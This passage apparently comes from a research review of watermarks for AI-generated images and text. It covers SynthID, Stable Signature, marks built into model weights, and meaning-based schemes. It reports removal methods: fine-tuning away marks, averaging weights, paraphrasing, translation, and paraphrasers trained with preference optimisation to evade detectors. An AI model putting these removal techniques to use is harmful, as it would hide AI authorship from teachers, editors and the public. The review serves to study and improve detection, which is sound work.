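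Someone removing a watermark can use even a yes-or-no detector to tell when to stop. Without one, they have to guess how much processing is enough, and may leave the mark readable or damage the picture more than necessary. Query limits slow trial and error with the detector, but they are harder to enforce when a service receives a million requests a day, because a few hundred attempts on one picture hardly stand out. The cryptographic defence by Lee and Chang protects marks in the initial noise, so it doesn't apply directly to SynthID's pixel mark.

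Keeping the detector closed prevents journalists, courts and voters from using the watermark, and outside researchers from measuring how often it fails. It also doesn't stop people from removing the watermark through regeneration, which requires no detector. It mainly protects against people who need the detector's feedback to remove the watermark with almost no visible change to the image.

Public access has also revealed possible false positives. Two weeks after the October release, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians said they weren't. Google then updated the tool. Some of the images may have passed through an AI editing feature without the politicians' knowledge, or the detector may have found watermarks that weren't there. In either case, a reader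 who sees the label could easily conclude that the whole picture is fake.

The false positive rate in Google's benchmark was 0.1%. At that rate, if half of a million daily requests were for unmarked images, the detector would wrongly flag 500 images a day. Google hasn't published the false positive rate for its public detector.

To control these errors, Gowal and colleagues compare a new image's score with those of n unmarked images set aside for the purpose:

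p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The operator flags the image only if p is below a chosen limit. With 9,999 images set aside, p can't fall below one in 10,000, so an operator who wants at most one false positive in a million needs at least 999,999. The operator can repeat the calculation with marked images to check whether the score is unusually low for a marked image. If the score would be normal for both groups, or for neither, the detector can report the result as inconclusive. The guarantee on false positives holds only if submitted images resemble the ones set aside, so an unfamiliar kind of photograph or editing software could still raise the error rate.

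As another safeguard, a provider could keep a compact description of every image it generates and require a flagged image to match one of them. A real photograph with a forged watermark would then usually fail the second check. But every new image increases storage costs and the chance of an accidental match, and Gowal and colleagues expect that a provider would have to delete older records. A genuine AI image whose record had been deleted could then fail the check too.

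People can also misread a negative result. *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* (ADM+S Centre) explains that the tool looks for a watermark, not for AI content in general. An AI-generated image will therefore test negative if its model doesn't use SynthID or if its watermark has disappeared. *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (Ziv, 2026) argues that such tools may leave the public worse off by creating false confidence in content marked as genuine. That risk grows as more people use the detector, unless the result makes clear that a missing watermark doesn't show whether AI made the image.

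Gowal and colleagues hope eventually to use cryptographic signatures to let anyone check a watermark. The key that checks an ordinary digital signature can't create a new one, so a provider can publish it without helping forgers. A watermark that worked the same way would make forgery harder, but it wouldn't prevent removal, since a remover could still use the public check to find out when the mark was gone.

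## Fine-tuning open-weight models that carry a watermark

Retraining an open-weight model can remove the watermark from everything it generates afterwards. Most people who retrain one want to teach it a subject, a language or a style, and may not know that it carries a watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) argues that sharing edited versions is one of the main uses of open models, citing almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, with more than 200 million downloads.

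### Why the mark has to be in the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a watermark at any stage, because users see only the result. Users of an open-weight model can skip a separate marking step. Fernandez and colleagues note that in the original Stable Diffusion code, this means disabling a single line. Users can also start an image from ordinary noise instead of marked noise, or let a language model pick its words without the green-list bonus. A watermark stays in the output by default only if the weights produce it.

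Gloaguen and colleagues define durability as a watermark's ability to survive changes to the model, as opposed to changes to its output. A text watermark can survive heavy editing of the text and still disappear when someone fine-tunes the model. The researchers are less concerned about forgery, because anyone with an open model can already make it write harmful text that carries the genuine watermark.

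### Stable Signature and its removal

To build Stable Signature's mark into the image decoder, Fernandez and colleagues first train a watermark encoder and extractor together, as for a pixel watermark, and then discard the encoder. Next they retrain the image decoder so that the extractor finds a chosen 48-bit message in every picture. This training minimises

L = L_message + λ · L_image

L_message = −Σ [m_k log p_k + (1 − m_k) log(1 − p_k)]

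where m_k is bit k of the message (0 or 1) and p_k is the extractor's estimate of the probability that this bit is 1. L_message is close to 0 when the extractor is confidently right about every bit. L_image measures the visible difference between the new picture and the one that the original decoder makes from the same latent. A larger λ keeps the pictures closer to the originals but makes the message harder to read. The retrained decoder hides most of the mark in textured areas and leaves plain backgrounds almost untouched.

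The retraining takes about a minute on one graphics processor, so a developer can give every customer a copy of the model with a different watermark message. Fernandez and colleagues estimated that they could trace 98% of unaltered images to the right copy among 100,000. After a combination of cropping, brightening and compression, the figure fell to 40%.

In their best-known result, the detector caught 90% of generated images cropped to 10% of their original size, with a threshold that allows one false positive in a million. It caught 99% of unaltered images even at one false positive in a billion.

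Fernandez and colleagues also trained the decoder further without L_message, as someone with the weights could. They found it difficult to remove much of the message before the images visibly deteriorated, which suggested that the mark was fairly safe in an open model.

Fernandez and colleagues were less optimistic about customers who average the weights of two copies. The averaged model keeps the bits that the two messages share, but the extractor's output is random for the bits that differ. Two random 48-bit messages share about 24 bits, and about half of the other 24 match each customer's message by chance. Images from the averaged model therefore match each message on about 36 bits, below the 41 that the detector requires. Fernandez and colleagues suggest choosing the messages with codes that can identify customers who pool their copies.

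In *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) overturned the 2023 finding that removing the mark through further training damages image quality. They fine-tuned the marked decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on ordinary, unmarked photographs and then generated 100 test images. The detector, set to allow at most one false positive in 10,000, missed more than 94% of them and on average read fewer than 66% of the bits correctly. The images looked almost the same as before fine-tuning. The damage in the 2023 test therefore came from how that test retrained the decoder, not from removing the mark itself.

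The training formula helps explain this. L_image is lowest when the decoder adds no mark, so only L_message keeps the mark in place. Training towards clean pictures without L_message pulls the decoder back to its original, unmarked state. The decoder can lose the mark and still produce images because the much larger denoising network has mostly determined what a picture shows before the decoder runs.

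An average of up to 66% is still above the 50% expected by chance, so a faint trace of the message may remain. A detector that pooled many images from one source might find this trace, but it would be little help with a single image.

*AuthenLoRA* (2025) describes watermarks in retrained decoders as only loosely coupled to image generation. For LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that teach an image model a new style without changing most of its weights, it proposes training the style and the watermark together so that they become entangled.

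### Putting a mark into a language model's weights

A language model can learn to write watermarked text by imitating a model that does so, a technique called distillation. Chenchen Gu and colleagues showed in 2024 that this works for several text watermarks. The teacher is the original model with the green-list bonus switched on, and the student is a copy that has to produce the same word probabilities without the bonus. Training minimises

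Σ_t KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

where q_t is the teacher's set of probabilities for word t, p_t is the student's, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are. It is 0 when they match.

Gloaguen and colleagues made a quarter of the vocabulary green and used a bonus of 2, which multiplies each green word's weight by e², or about 7.4. If every word fitted equally well, this would raise the green words' share of the probability from 25% to 71%. The previous word determines which words are green, so the student in effect has to learn a vast table of favoured word pairs. Afterwards, an ordinary green-list detector can detect the watermark in the student's text.

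*GaussMark* (2025) describes a mark that needs no training. The developer adds a small amount of secret random noise, ε, to some of the model's weights. To test a text x, the detector calculates

Z = ε · ∇ log p(x) / (σ · |∇ log p(x)|)

where p(x) is the probability that the model without the noise would write x, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to make x more probable. Text from the noisy model tends to be text that the noise made more probable, so this direction lines up slightly with ε and Z is high. For a text written without the noise, Z behaves like a draw from a standard bell curve. GaussMark doesn't slow down generation, but its inventors want more research on how it affects text quality before anyone deploys it.

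A third method works only in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and use a router to send each token to a few of them. te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, train three secretly chosen experts to favour a fixed green list, while the rest of the model stays as it was. To check a text, the owner runs it through a private copy of the marked model to see where those three experts would have acted. The score is

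Z = (H − Σ μ_t) / √(Σ μ_t (1 − μ_t))

where H is the number of green tokens that follow those positions, and μ_t is the probability that the unmarked model would have chosen a green token there. It resembles the ordinary green-list score, but it replaces the fixed green share g with a separate expectation for each position. A predictable token that happens to be green therefore adds almost nothing.

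In one of the tested models, the chosen experts act on about 37% of tokens, or 111 positions in a 300-token text. If the unmarked model gave green tokens a 25% chance at each position, about 28 would be green, give or take 5. A text with 45 green tokens at those positions would have a z-score of 3.8.

Across eight models, the detector caught an average of 92.5% of marked 300-token texts at a false-positive rate of about 1%. It caught only about half of marked 100-token texts. When te Lintelo and colleagues set the detection threshold using only the unmarked model's own writing, the detector wrongly flagged 4.7% of human texts for one model, so they also included human writing, text from an unrelated model and text from a fine-tuned version of the same model.

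### Detection after ordinary fine-tuning

Te Lintelo and colleagues compared all three marks in two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They trained each marked model for 1,000 more steps on a public collection of web text. The table shows the share of marked texts that the detectors caught, with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate.

| Watermark | OLMoE before | OLMoE after | DeepSeek before | DeepSeek after |
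|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 90.1% | 17.2% | 85.8% | 18.6% |
| GaussMark | 88.1% | 38.5% | 86.3% | 37.2% |
| Mixture-of-experts mark | 95.3% | 60.4% | 91.6% | 65.5% |

The detection rate for the mixture-of-experts watermark fell mostly in the first 500 steps, then levelled off. Fine-tuning didn't make false positives more common. When the researchers fine-tuned an unwatermarked model in the same way, the detector flagged between 0.8% and 1.2% of its texts.

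The mixture-of-experts mark also damaged the models least, lowering average scores on five standard tests of ability by at most 0.5 percentage points, compared with about 3 for GaussMark and 5 to 6 for the distilled mark.

The comparison probably favours the new method somewhat, because its inventors ran the test and had to adapt GaussMark, a method designed for models without experts. The new method also assumes that a thief has stolen the marked weights while the owner keeps the unmarked version private. Anyone with both versions could compare them and see which experts had changed, so an open-weight developer that had already published the unmarked model would get much less protection.

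Gloaguen and colleagues found similar losses a year earlier in Llama 2, a conventional open-weight model. They tested a wider range of changes, with 100 texts for each and a more lenient false-positive rate of 5%. The table shows the detection rates for two of their watermarks.

| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Storing the weights in 4 bits each | 98–99% | 95–97% |
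| Deleting half of the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| 2,500 steps on maths, through a LoRA adapter | 99% | 96% |
| 2,500 steps on maths, all weights | 55% | 66% |
| 2,500 steps on web text, all weights | 22% | 29% |

Shrinking a model, by storing each weight less precisely or deleting the least useful weights, barely affected either watermark. These methods are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, including the watermark. Fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour, and it weakened the watermarks much more.

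The maths results look better partly because the researchers tested the models on news-style text. Fine-tuning weakens a watermark most in the kind of text used for the fine-tuning. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues measured this in Llama 3.1 in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026). They started with a distilled watermark that the detector caught about 98% of the time, then fine-tuned copies of the model on German or maths. Detection fell to between 15% and 25% on the kind of text used for fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other text. A developer who checks the watermark only on general text could therefore overestimate how well it survives in a specialised model.

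### Why harmless training erodes the mark

Ordinary text works against a green-list mark, even when the person who chose it has never heard of watermarks. At each position in the training text, one step of fine-tuning changes the model's score for a word v in proportion to

1[v comes next] − p(v)

where the first term is 1 if v is the actual next word and 0 if it isn't, and p(v) is the probability that the model gave it. Averaged over many texts, this equals how often v really comes next minus how often the model expects it.

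In the earlier example, the marked model gives green words 71% of the probability, but people who don't know the lists use them only 25% of the time. Fine-tuning on these people's writing corrects the surplus like any other prediction error, lowering the scores of green words as a group until the surplus is gone.

This may also explain why the mark fades fastest in text on the subject of the new training, since most corrections apply to word pairs common there. The mixture-of-experts mark may last longer because the router sends each token to only a few experts, so the three experts that carry the mark receive fewer corrections than weights that process every token.

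Training on marked text can instead add the mark to a model. When te Lintelo and colleagues trained Llama 3 on text from their marked models, the detector flagged 79% to 81% of its texts, compared with about 1.4% of texts from a copy trained on unmarked output. This happened even though Llama 3 is a conventional model with no experts. A mark can spread to another developer's model through training data, so a positive result doesn't always identify the model that wrote the text.

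Developers can make a watermark last longer by training it in more thoroughly. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green-list watermark into GPT-2, a small older model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. They tested both an existing model and one trained from scratch on watermarked probabilities. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths, the detector caught 81% of texts from the existing model and 91% from the one trained from scratch, compared with 48% after the usual amount of distillation, all at a 1% false positive rate. After the same number of steps on web text, it caught 63% from the existing model and 57% from the one trained from scratch, compared with 47%. The gain on web text is modest for more than 200 times as much training data, and the training would cost far more for a large modern model.

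Some of a mark lost to fine-tuning can also come back. Users often blend the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the original so that it doesn't forget its general skills, and if the original carries a mark, the blend regains part of it. Scharff and colleagues prepare a model for this during distillation. At each step, they temporarily mix the marked weights θ with the unmarked original weights θ₀,

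θ_mix = α θ + (1 − α) θ₀

with α chosen at random between 0.1 and 1, and adjust θ so that the mixture also writes marked text. When they later blended models fine-tuned on German and maths, the mark was easier to detect than in either model alone. With ordinary distillation, blending didn't reliably bring about this recovery. The method made little difference to detection before any fine-tuning or blending, at 98.0% compared with 98.7% for ordinary distillation on English text.

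### WAPITI and the cost of removal

Another approach is to make the mark hard to lose without harming the model. *WAPITI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that distillation can ruin an already fine-tuned model. It tested three ways to combine a watermark with maths training in Llama 2. In all three, the model's score on school maths problems fell almost to zero, and the mark was still hard to detect.

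WAPITI avoids this by distilling the mark into the general-purpose base model and copying only the resulting change in the weights:

θ_marked = θ_tuned + λ (θ_base,marked − θ_base)

Here θ_tuned is the fine-tuned model, θ_base is the base model it came from, and λ sets the strength of the watermark. The fine-tuned model needs no further training, and the developer can reuse the same change for every model built on that base.

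Chen and colleagues found that the change that adds the mark is almost at right angles to the change that adds a skill, so the two can be added together and each stays mostly intact. The marked Llama models did about as well as before on maths and general knowledge questions.

Chen and colleagues measured detection as the probability that a marked text scores higher than a human-written one, so 50% is chance. With a green-list mark, detection was 92% for the maths model but only 61% for a chat model built on the smaller Pythia. These figures aren't comparable with detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, which are usually much lower for the same detector.

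The researchers then fine-tuned the marked maths and question-answering models on web text. Within 400 steps, both the mark and the models' special skills had declined sharply. Chen and colleagues conclude that WAPITI ties the mark to the skills, so anyone who removes the mark also loses what made the model useful. Even if they are right, they go too far in listing the method as having no vulnerability, since fine-tuning weakened the mark considerably in their own test.

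It is also unclear whether WAPITI causes the loss of maths skill. A maths model trained on general web text tends to forget some maths whether or not it carries a watermark. Testing whether the watermark and the skill are linked would require giving an unmarked maths model the same training and seeing whether it forgot less. The weight changes that add the watermark and the maths skill are at right angles to each other, which makes WAPITI possible and suggests that the two are largely separate. Someone who continued to train the model on maths might keep the skill while the watermark faded, as it did in the maths experiments of Gloaguen and colleagues.

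WAPITI also depends on keeping the change in the weights secret, because anyone who obtained it could subtract it. Chen and colleagues recommend protecting it like a secret key. As with the mixture-of-experts mark, keeping it secret is difficult for a developer that has already released the same model without a mark.

### Safety training and ownership marks

Many developers finish a model with safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair it minimises

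−log S(β · [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))])

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, β is a constant, and S is a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model improves by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested in *SAME* whether DPO removes a watermark they designed. A language model normally converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. SAME gives every token a second, secret embedding and trains the model to answer questions written in either form. The owner keeps the secret embeddings and can later use them to put questions to a suspect model. A model derived from the owner's should be able to answer these questions, which should be only noise to an unrelated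 model.

After each round of DPO on a public safety dataset, Song and colleagues asked the model questions in both forms. The quality of its answers stayed largely stable in both, so the safety training did little damage to the watermark.

SAME also partly survived ordinary fine-tuning. Song and colleagues had trained the model to give a particular name when asked, in secret embeddings, which watermark it carried. It still did so every time after fine-tuning on any of nine datasets. It was less reliable at answering other questions in the secret embeddings. After fine-tuning on a four-option multiple-choice test, it answered 28% of them correctly, when guessing would get 25%. Training on deliberately distorted inputs also damaged the watermark. Afterwards, the model answered a question about phones, asked in the secret embeddings, with a remark about the sum of two numbers.

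SAME is an ownership mark, which shows whether one model descends from another. To check it, the owner has to feed secret embeddings directly into the suspect model, which an ordinary chat service doesn't allow. A provenance watermark has to be readable in the output alone, because a teacher or newspaper editor with a suspicious paragraph usually has no access to the model that wrote it. SAME leaves no signal in the model's ordinary writing, so it can't help them. When Song and colleagues trained a smaller model on ordinary text from a SAME-marked model, it didn't learn to interpret the secret embeddings. The mixture-of-experts mark, however, did pass to a model trained on the marked model's output.

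The DPO result therefore doesn't show that a green-list mark in the weights would survive safety training. The mark might survive DPO better than ordinary fine-tuning, because DPO compares two answers. If neither writer knew the green lists, both answers should contain about the same share of green words, so the training would neither reward nor punish the surplus of green words much. Song and colleagues didn't test this, and Gloaguen and colleagues left preference training out of their experiments because users of open models seldom did it. Developers who rely on a text mark in the weights would need to measure detection again after safety training, or add the mark afterwards and check that the model still refuses the requests it should.

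## Rewriting watermarked text

Paraphrasing, translation and style polishing weaken a text watermark because the person or model choosing the new words doesn't have the secret lists. Correcting a few commas changes little, but a second model that makes an essay sound more formal may replace most of its wording.

The loss of a watermark is often unintentional. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) imitated users who rework a chatbot's answer before reposting it. The researchers generated texts from five prompts with the open-source version of SynthID's text watermark, then had GPT-4o paraphrase and summarise them. The watermark could be harder to detect in the new versions even when they kept the original meaning, although five prompts are too few to show how often this happens.

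### Why a few new words cost so much

A detector needs more than the word it is checking. It also needs the earlier words that determined which choices the watermark favoured at that point. If the rule uses the previous H words, changing one word spoils the evidence at its own position and at the next H positions. Suppose a rewrite keeps each word with probability s, independently of the others. The share of positions that still carry the signal is then

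s^(H + 1)

The green-list watermark described earlier uses one previous word, so a rewrite has to replace about 42% of the words to reduce the signal to a third of its strength. If the watermark used four previous words, replacing 20% would have the same effect.

Real rewrites usually weaken the watermark less than this formula predicts, because they keep names, technical terms and whole phrases. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) notes that someone who doesn't know the watermarking rule can be sure of removing the mark only if the new text repeats no run of tokens from the old one. Even a single long word can be such a run, since models often build long words from several tokens.

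*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that does not depend on neighbouring words. It takes the randomness for each word from a long secret sequence, and the detector looks for the best alignment between the text and that sequence. An inserted or deleted word then shifts the alignment but leaves the watermark in the surrounding words intact. In tests with two small models, the detector could reliably find the watermark in as few as 35 tokens after random edits to 40–50% of them. Some automated paraphrasers did more damage than random edits.

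### How length makes up for a weaker signal

The 200-word text in the earlier example had 150 green words, 50 more than expected by chance, and a z-score of about 7. If a third of that surplus remains after a rewrite, the text has about 117 green words and its z-score falls to 2.4. The detector's threshold is 4, so it doesn't flag the rewritten text.

A longer text with the same weak surplus would still trigger the alarm. If the green share is g(1 + e), where e is the relative surplus, the detector needs about

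T = z² (1 − g) / (g e²)

words to reach a score of z. The rewritten text has e = 1/6, so with g = 0.5 and z = 4, T comes to 576 words. The unedited text needed only 64. Because e is squared, each further loss is more expensive: if only a tenth of the original surplus survives, the detector needs 6,400 words.

Researchers initially disagreed about how well paraphrasing removes watermarks. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) introduced a paraphrasing model called DIPPER and reported that its rewrites easily evaded the detectors of the time while keeping the meaning. Kirchenbauer and colleagues replied that paraphrasing weakens a watermark without eliminating it, so researchers should ask how much text a detector needs rather than whether it succeeds at one fixed length.

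"On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models" tested the green-list watermark on texts rewritten by DIPPER and GPT-3.5. Detection was measured by AUC, as in the WAPITI tests, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was above 0.999 before rewriting. Afterwards it was above 0.85 for 200-token texts and above 0.9 for 600-token texts. Volunteers who tried to remove the mark by rewriting texts by hand were more effective than the software, but the detector could still usually find the mark after about 800 tokens, with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. A quarter of the vocabulary was green in that test. By the formula above, needing 800 tokens means that readers would not notice the excess of green tokens, which made up roughly 32% of the rewritten texts.

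If the scores of marked and unmarked texts form bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 catches only about 30% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Paraphrasers also tend to shorten texts. GPT-3.5 cut 600-token texts to about 300, and halving the length lowers the z-score by about another 30%. The reply therefore holds for long reports and large collections of posts from one source, but only weakly for a single product review or email.

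Mixing marked text with other writing also weakens the score. If someone pastes the original 200 words into 2,000 words of their own, the surplus is still 50, but the count now typically varies by about 23 by chance, so z is only 2.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest searching for the stretch of text with the highest score, which could recover the original 7. The detector then needs a higher threshold, because checking many stretches makes a high score more likely to occur by chance.

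### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses in Gemini, picks each word through a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the steps:

1. The software combines the previous four tokens with a secret key to produce a random seed.
2. The seed assigns every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
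3. The software draws candidates from the model's own probabilities. A likely token can appear several times. A three-round tournament needs eight candidates.
4. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher first-round score in each pair, breaking ties by chance.
5. It pairs the winners again, using the second-round scores, and continues until one candidate remains. That candidate becomes the next token.

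Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Drawing candidates for all of them would take more than a billion samples per token, but the software can calculate the effect of each round directly. If p(v) is the probability of token v before a round, the probability afterwards is

p′(v) = p(v) · (1 + g(v) − q)

where g(v) is the token's score in that round and q is the total probability of all the tokens that score 1. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and only "overcast" scores 1. Its probability rises from 50% to 75%, and that of "grey" falls to 25%. With a different seed the result could be the reverse. Over many seeds the two effects cancel, so each word keeps its original probability on average.

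If one word is certain, g(v) and q are equal and nothing changes, so that position carries no watermark signal. Each round also reduces the uncertainty about the next word, so later rounds can add less signal.

To check a text, the detector rebuilds the seeds from the words and the key, then averages all the scores:

score = (1 / mT) · Σ_t Σ_l g_l(x_t)

Here m is the number of rounds, T is the number of tokens, and g_l(x_t) is the score of token t in round l. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. *Vaporizer* (2026) measured averages of 0.563 for marked text and 0.501 for unmarked. For 200 tokens and 30 rounds, that gap is nearly ten times the typical chance variation.

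Google tested whether watermarking affected quality in about 20 million Gemini responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% between watermarked and unwatermarked responses, and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. On a smaller model, the tournament sampling that adds the watermark slowed generation by 0.57%.

Better models may be harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human preferences, which developers use to make answers more helpful and safer, can reduce variety further. This training can therefore weaken a text watermark even if nobody edits the text.

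In *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026) proved that the simple average score becomes vulnerable as the number of rounds increases, and that a Bayesian score is less vulnerable.

### SynthID-Text after a rewrite

Google acknowledges in its paper that paraphrasing weakens the watermark. In a test in the paper's supplement, paraphrasing reduced the AUC to 0.7 for texts of 1,000 tokens, according to *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024). In their own stricter test, the three ETH Zurich researchers generated texts of about 1,000 tokens with Llama 2 and paraphrased them with DIPPER. They counted a removal as successful only if the rewrite was a good paraphrase and the detector missed it at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000.

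The paraphraser succeeded more than 90% of the time. Against two established green-list watermarks, it succeeded 2% and 26% of the time.

The result is consistent with Google's figure. If scores follow a bell curve, a detector with an AUC of 0.7 would catch only about 1% of marked texts at that false-positive rate. The result also shows that some watermarks can become hard to detect even in long texts, since 1,000 tokens is longer than most emails and many essays.

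Jovanović and colleagues attribute most of the weakness to SynthID's use of four previous tokens. A longer context breaks more easily when somebody edits the text, but it also makes the watermark harder to forge, because it rarely repeats often enough for a forger to learn which words follow it. The researchers tried to learn each watermark's patterns from a large set of marked answers and then imitate them. More than 80% of their forgeries succeeded against the established green-list schemes, but only 4% succeeded against SynthID-Text, rising to 15% when they tripled the number of answers. Google's design therefore protects well against someone who wants to blame Gemini for a text it didn't write, but much less against someone who wants to hide that Gemini wrote it.

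In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) tested shorter texts and a wider range of changes. They used 200 watermarked texts and 200 human-written ones, each 200 tokens long, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of watermarked texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. It fell from 1.00 before any changes to 0.84 after the heaviest paraphrasing they tried, and to 0.71 after translation into Chinese and back.

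With equal numbers of marked and human texts, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 score of 0.67, so a detector that scores 0.71 is close to useless. Han and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score in each test, which allowed many false positives. After the Chinese round trip, the detector caught 67.5% of marked texts but wrongly flagged 22.5% of human ones, an error rate too high for any school or platform to work with.

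Replacing words with synonyms did surprisingly little harm to watermark detection. With a target of replacing 70% of the words, the F1 score was still 0.88. If the software had changed 70% of the words at random, only about 0.2% of the five-word runs that the watermark depends on would have survived. It probably changed far fewer, because it hid a word and replaced it with another language model's most likely prediction, which is often the original word.

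The F1 score also varied with the language used for the round trip, at 0.74 for French, 0.81 for Italian and 0.82 for Japanese. Han and colleagues think that the quality of the translation software matters more than the language, because poor translations change more of the wording. *Vaporizer*, by contrast, found that translation was the least effective of the methods it tried against SynthID-Text and paraphrasing the most effective. Claims that a watermark is robust to translation are therefore hard to interpret unless they name the translation software.

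### Watermarks tied to meaning

One obvious response to rewrites that change the words but keep the meaning is to tie the watermark to the meaning. Han and colleagues' method, SynGuard, combines SynthID-Text with an older watermark called SIR. A second language model represents the meaning of the preceding text as a list of numbers, and a trained network turns that list into preferences for the next word. Passages with similar meanings produce similar preferences, even if they use different words.

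The detector's score is

s = d · (s_meaning + 1) / 2 + (1 − d) · s_SynthID

where s_meaning measures how well the words fit the meaning-based preferences, s_SynthID is the usual average, and d sets the balance between them. After a thorough rewrite, s_SynthID returns to about 0.5, and any remaining evidence has to come from the first part.

SynGuard raised the F1 score by an average of 11.1% across the tests. The table shows the percentages of watermarked texts detected and human-written texts wrongly flagged in three of them.

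| Change | SynthID-Text: caught / wrongly flagged | F1 | SynGuard: caught / wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, 70% target | 82% / 3.5% | 0.88 | 96% / 3% | 0.97 |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 89.5% / 23% | 0.84 | 90% / 5% | 0.92 |
| Mixed into ten times as much other text | 100% / 43.5% | 0.82 | 98.5% / 22.5% | 0.89 |

The most useful gain is the drop in false positives after paraphrasing, from 23% to 5%. Han and colleagues also offer a proof that the watermark survives any rewrite that keeps the meaning, but the proof assumes that the new words will fit the old preferences nearly as well as the original words did, which is most of what needs to be proved.

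Generation took 12.9 seconds, about twice the 6.1 seconds that SynthID-Text alone took on the same hardware. Han and colleagues consider the overhead acceptable because SIR alone is equally slow. A company that answers millions of requests a day would probably find it too slow, since SynthID-Text's tournament sampling adds less than 1% to generation time.

*SemStamp* (2023) watermarks whole sentences instead of words. It divides the space of possible meanings into regions, secretly marks some of them, and has the model redraft each sentence until its meaning falls in a marked region. A paraphrase usually stays in the same region. If a quarter of the regions are marked, the model needs about four drafts per sentence. Because a text has far fewer sentences than words, each sentence that a rewrite moves out of a marked region weakens the evidence more. All ten sentences of a text would fall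 in marked regions by chance about once in a million texts, but if a rewrite moves three of them out, the evidence is much weaker, because at least seven of ten would fall in marked regions by chance about once in 285 texts.

Meaning-based marks can also help with translation. *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025) describes XSIR, a version of SIR that reduces the watermark loss caused by translation. *DualGuard* (2025) reports an AUC above 0.95 after GPT-4.1 reworded its marked texts or translated them into Chinese and back. That is much better than SynthID-Text's 0.7, although the two tests used different texts and rewriting tools. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 would still miss about half of the marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

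The DIPPER paper proposed a different kind of defence, retrieval, along with its paraphraser. The provider stores everything its model writes and compares a suspicious text with the archive by meaning rather than exact wording, which significantly improved detection of paraphrases. Dathathri and colleagues object that the provider must keep and search all its users' conversations, which raises privacy concerns.

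### Paraphrasers tuned to evade detection

Most of these tests used general-purpose paraphrasers not trained to remove watermarks. By contrast, Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, used direct preference optimisation, the safety-training method described earlier, to train small open models to prefer rewrites that keep a text's quality but remove its watermark. The researchers knew how the watermarks worked but had neither the provider's secret key nor access to its detector.

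The tuned paraphrasers evaded detection more than 96% of the time, at a false-positive rate of 1%. In a comparison on one of the watermarks, untuned models evaded detection between 62% and 86% of the time. Tuning took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and cost under $10. Paraphrasers tuned against one watermark also evaded others at least 94% of the time, probably because all four main watermarks in the study act on individual tokens. The researchers report consistent results in further tests, including on SynthID-Text and SIR.

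In one example, a watermarked passage about *Don Quixote* had 163 green tokens and 36 red ones. An untuned model's paraphrase had 125 green and 69 red, and a tuned model's had 81 green and 78 red. If half the vocabulary was green, the z-scores were about 9.0, 4.0 and 0.2.

Tuning also undermines the argument that longer texts remain detectable. At around 500 tokens, an unmarked text had about a 10% chance of scoring as high as a typical rewrite from the untuned paraphraser, and about a 40% chance of scoring as high as one from the tuned paraphraser. If the surplus per token stayed the same, that chance would fall to 1% at about 1,700 tokens for the untuned rewrites and about 42,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, for the tuned ones.

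Diaa and colleagues judged the quality of the rewrites mainly with another language model, and they acknowledge that its ratings may not match human judgement. They tested existing watermarks but not defences designed to resist tuned paraphrasers.

### Claude's watermark

Claude's version of SynthID-Text is the newest large deployment. Anthropic adopted it to comply with EU law, according to the company's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026). When several words would do equally well, Claude normally picks one using a random number. Watermarking instead computes that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Anthropic compares this to a board game where players use the digits of pi instead of dice. The players find the moves just as unpredictable, but someone who knows the digits can later check whether the game followed them.

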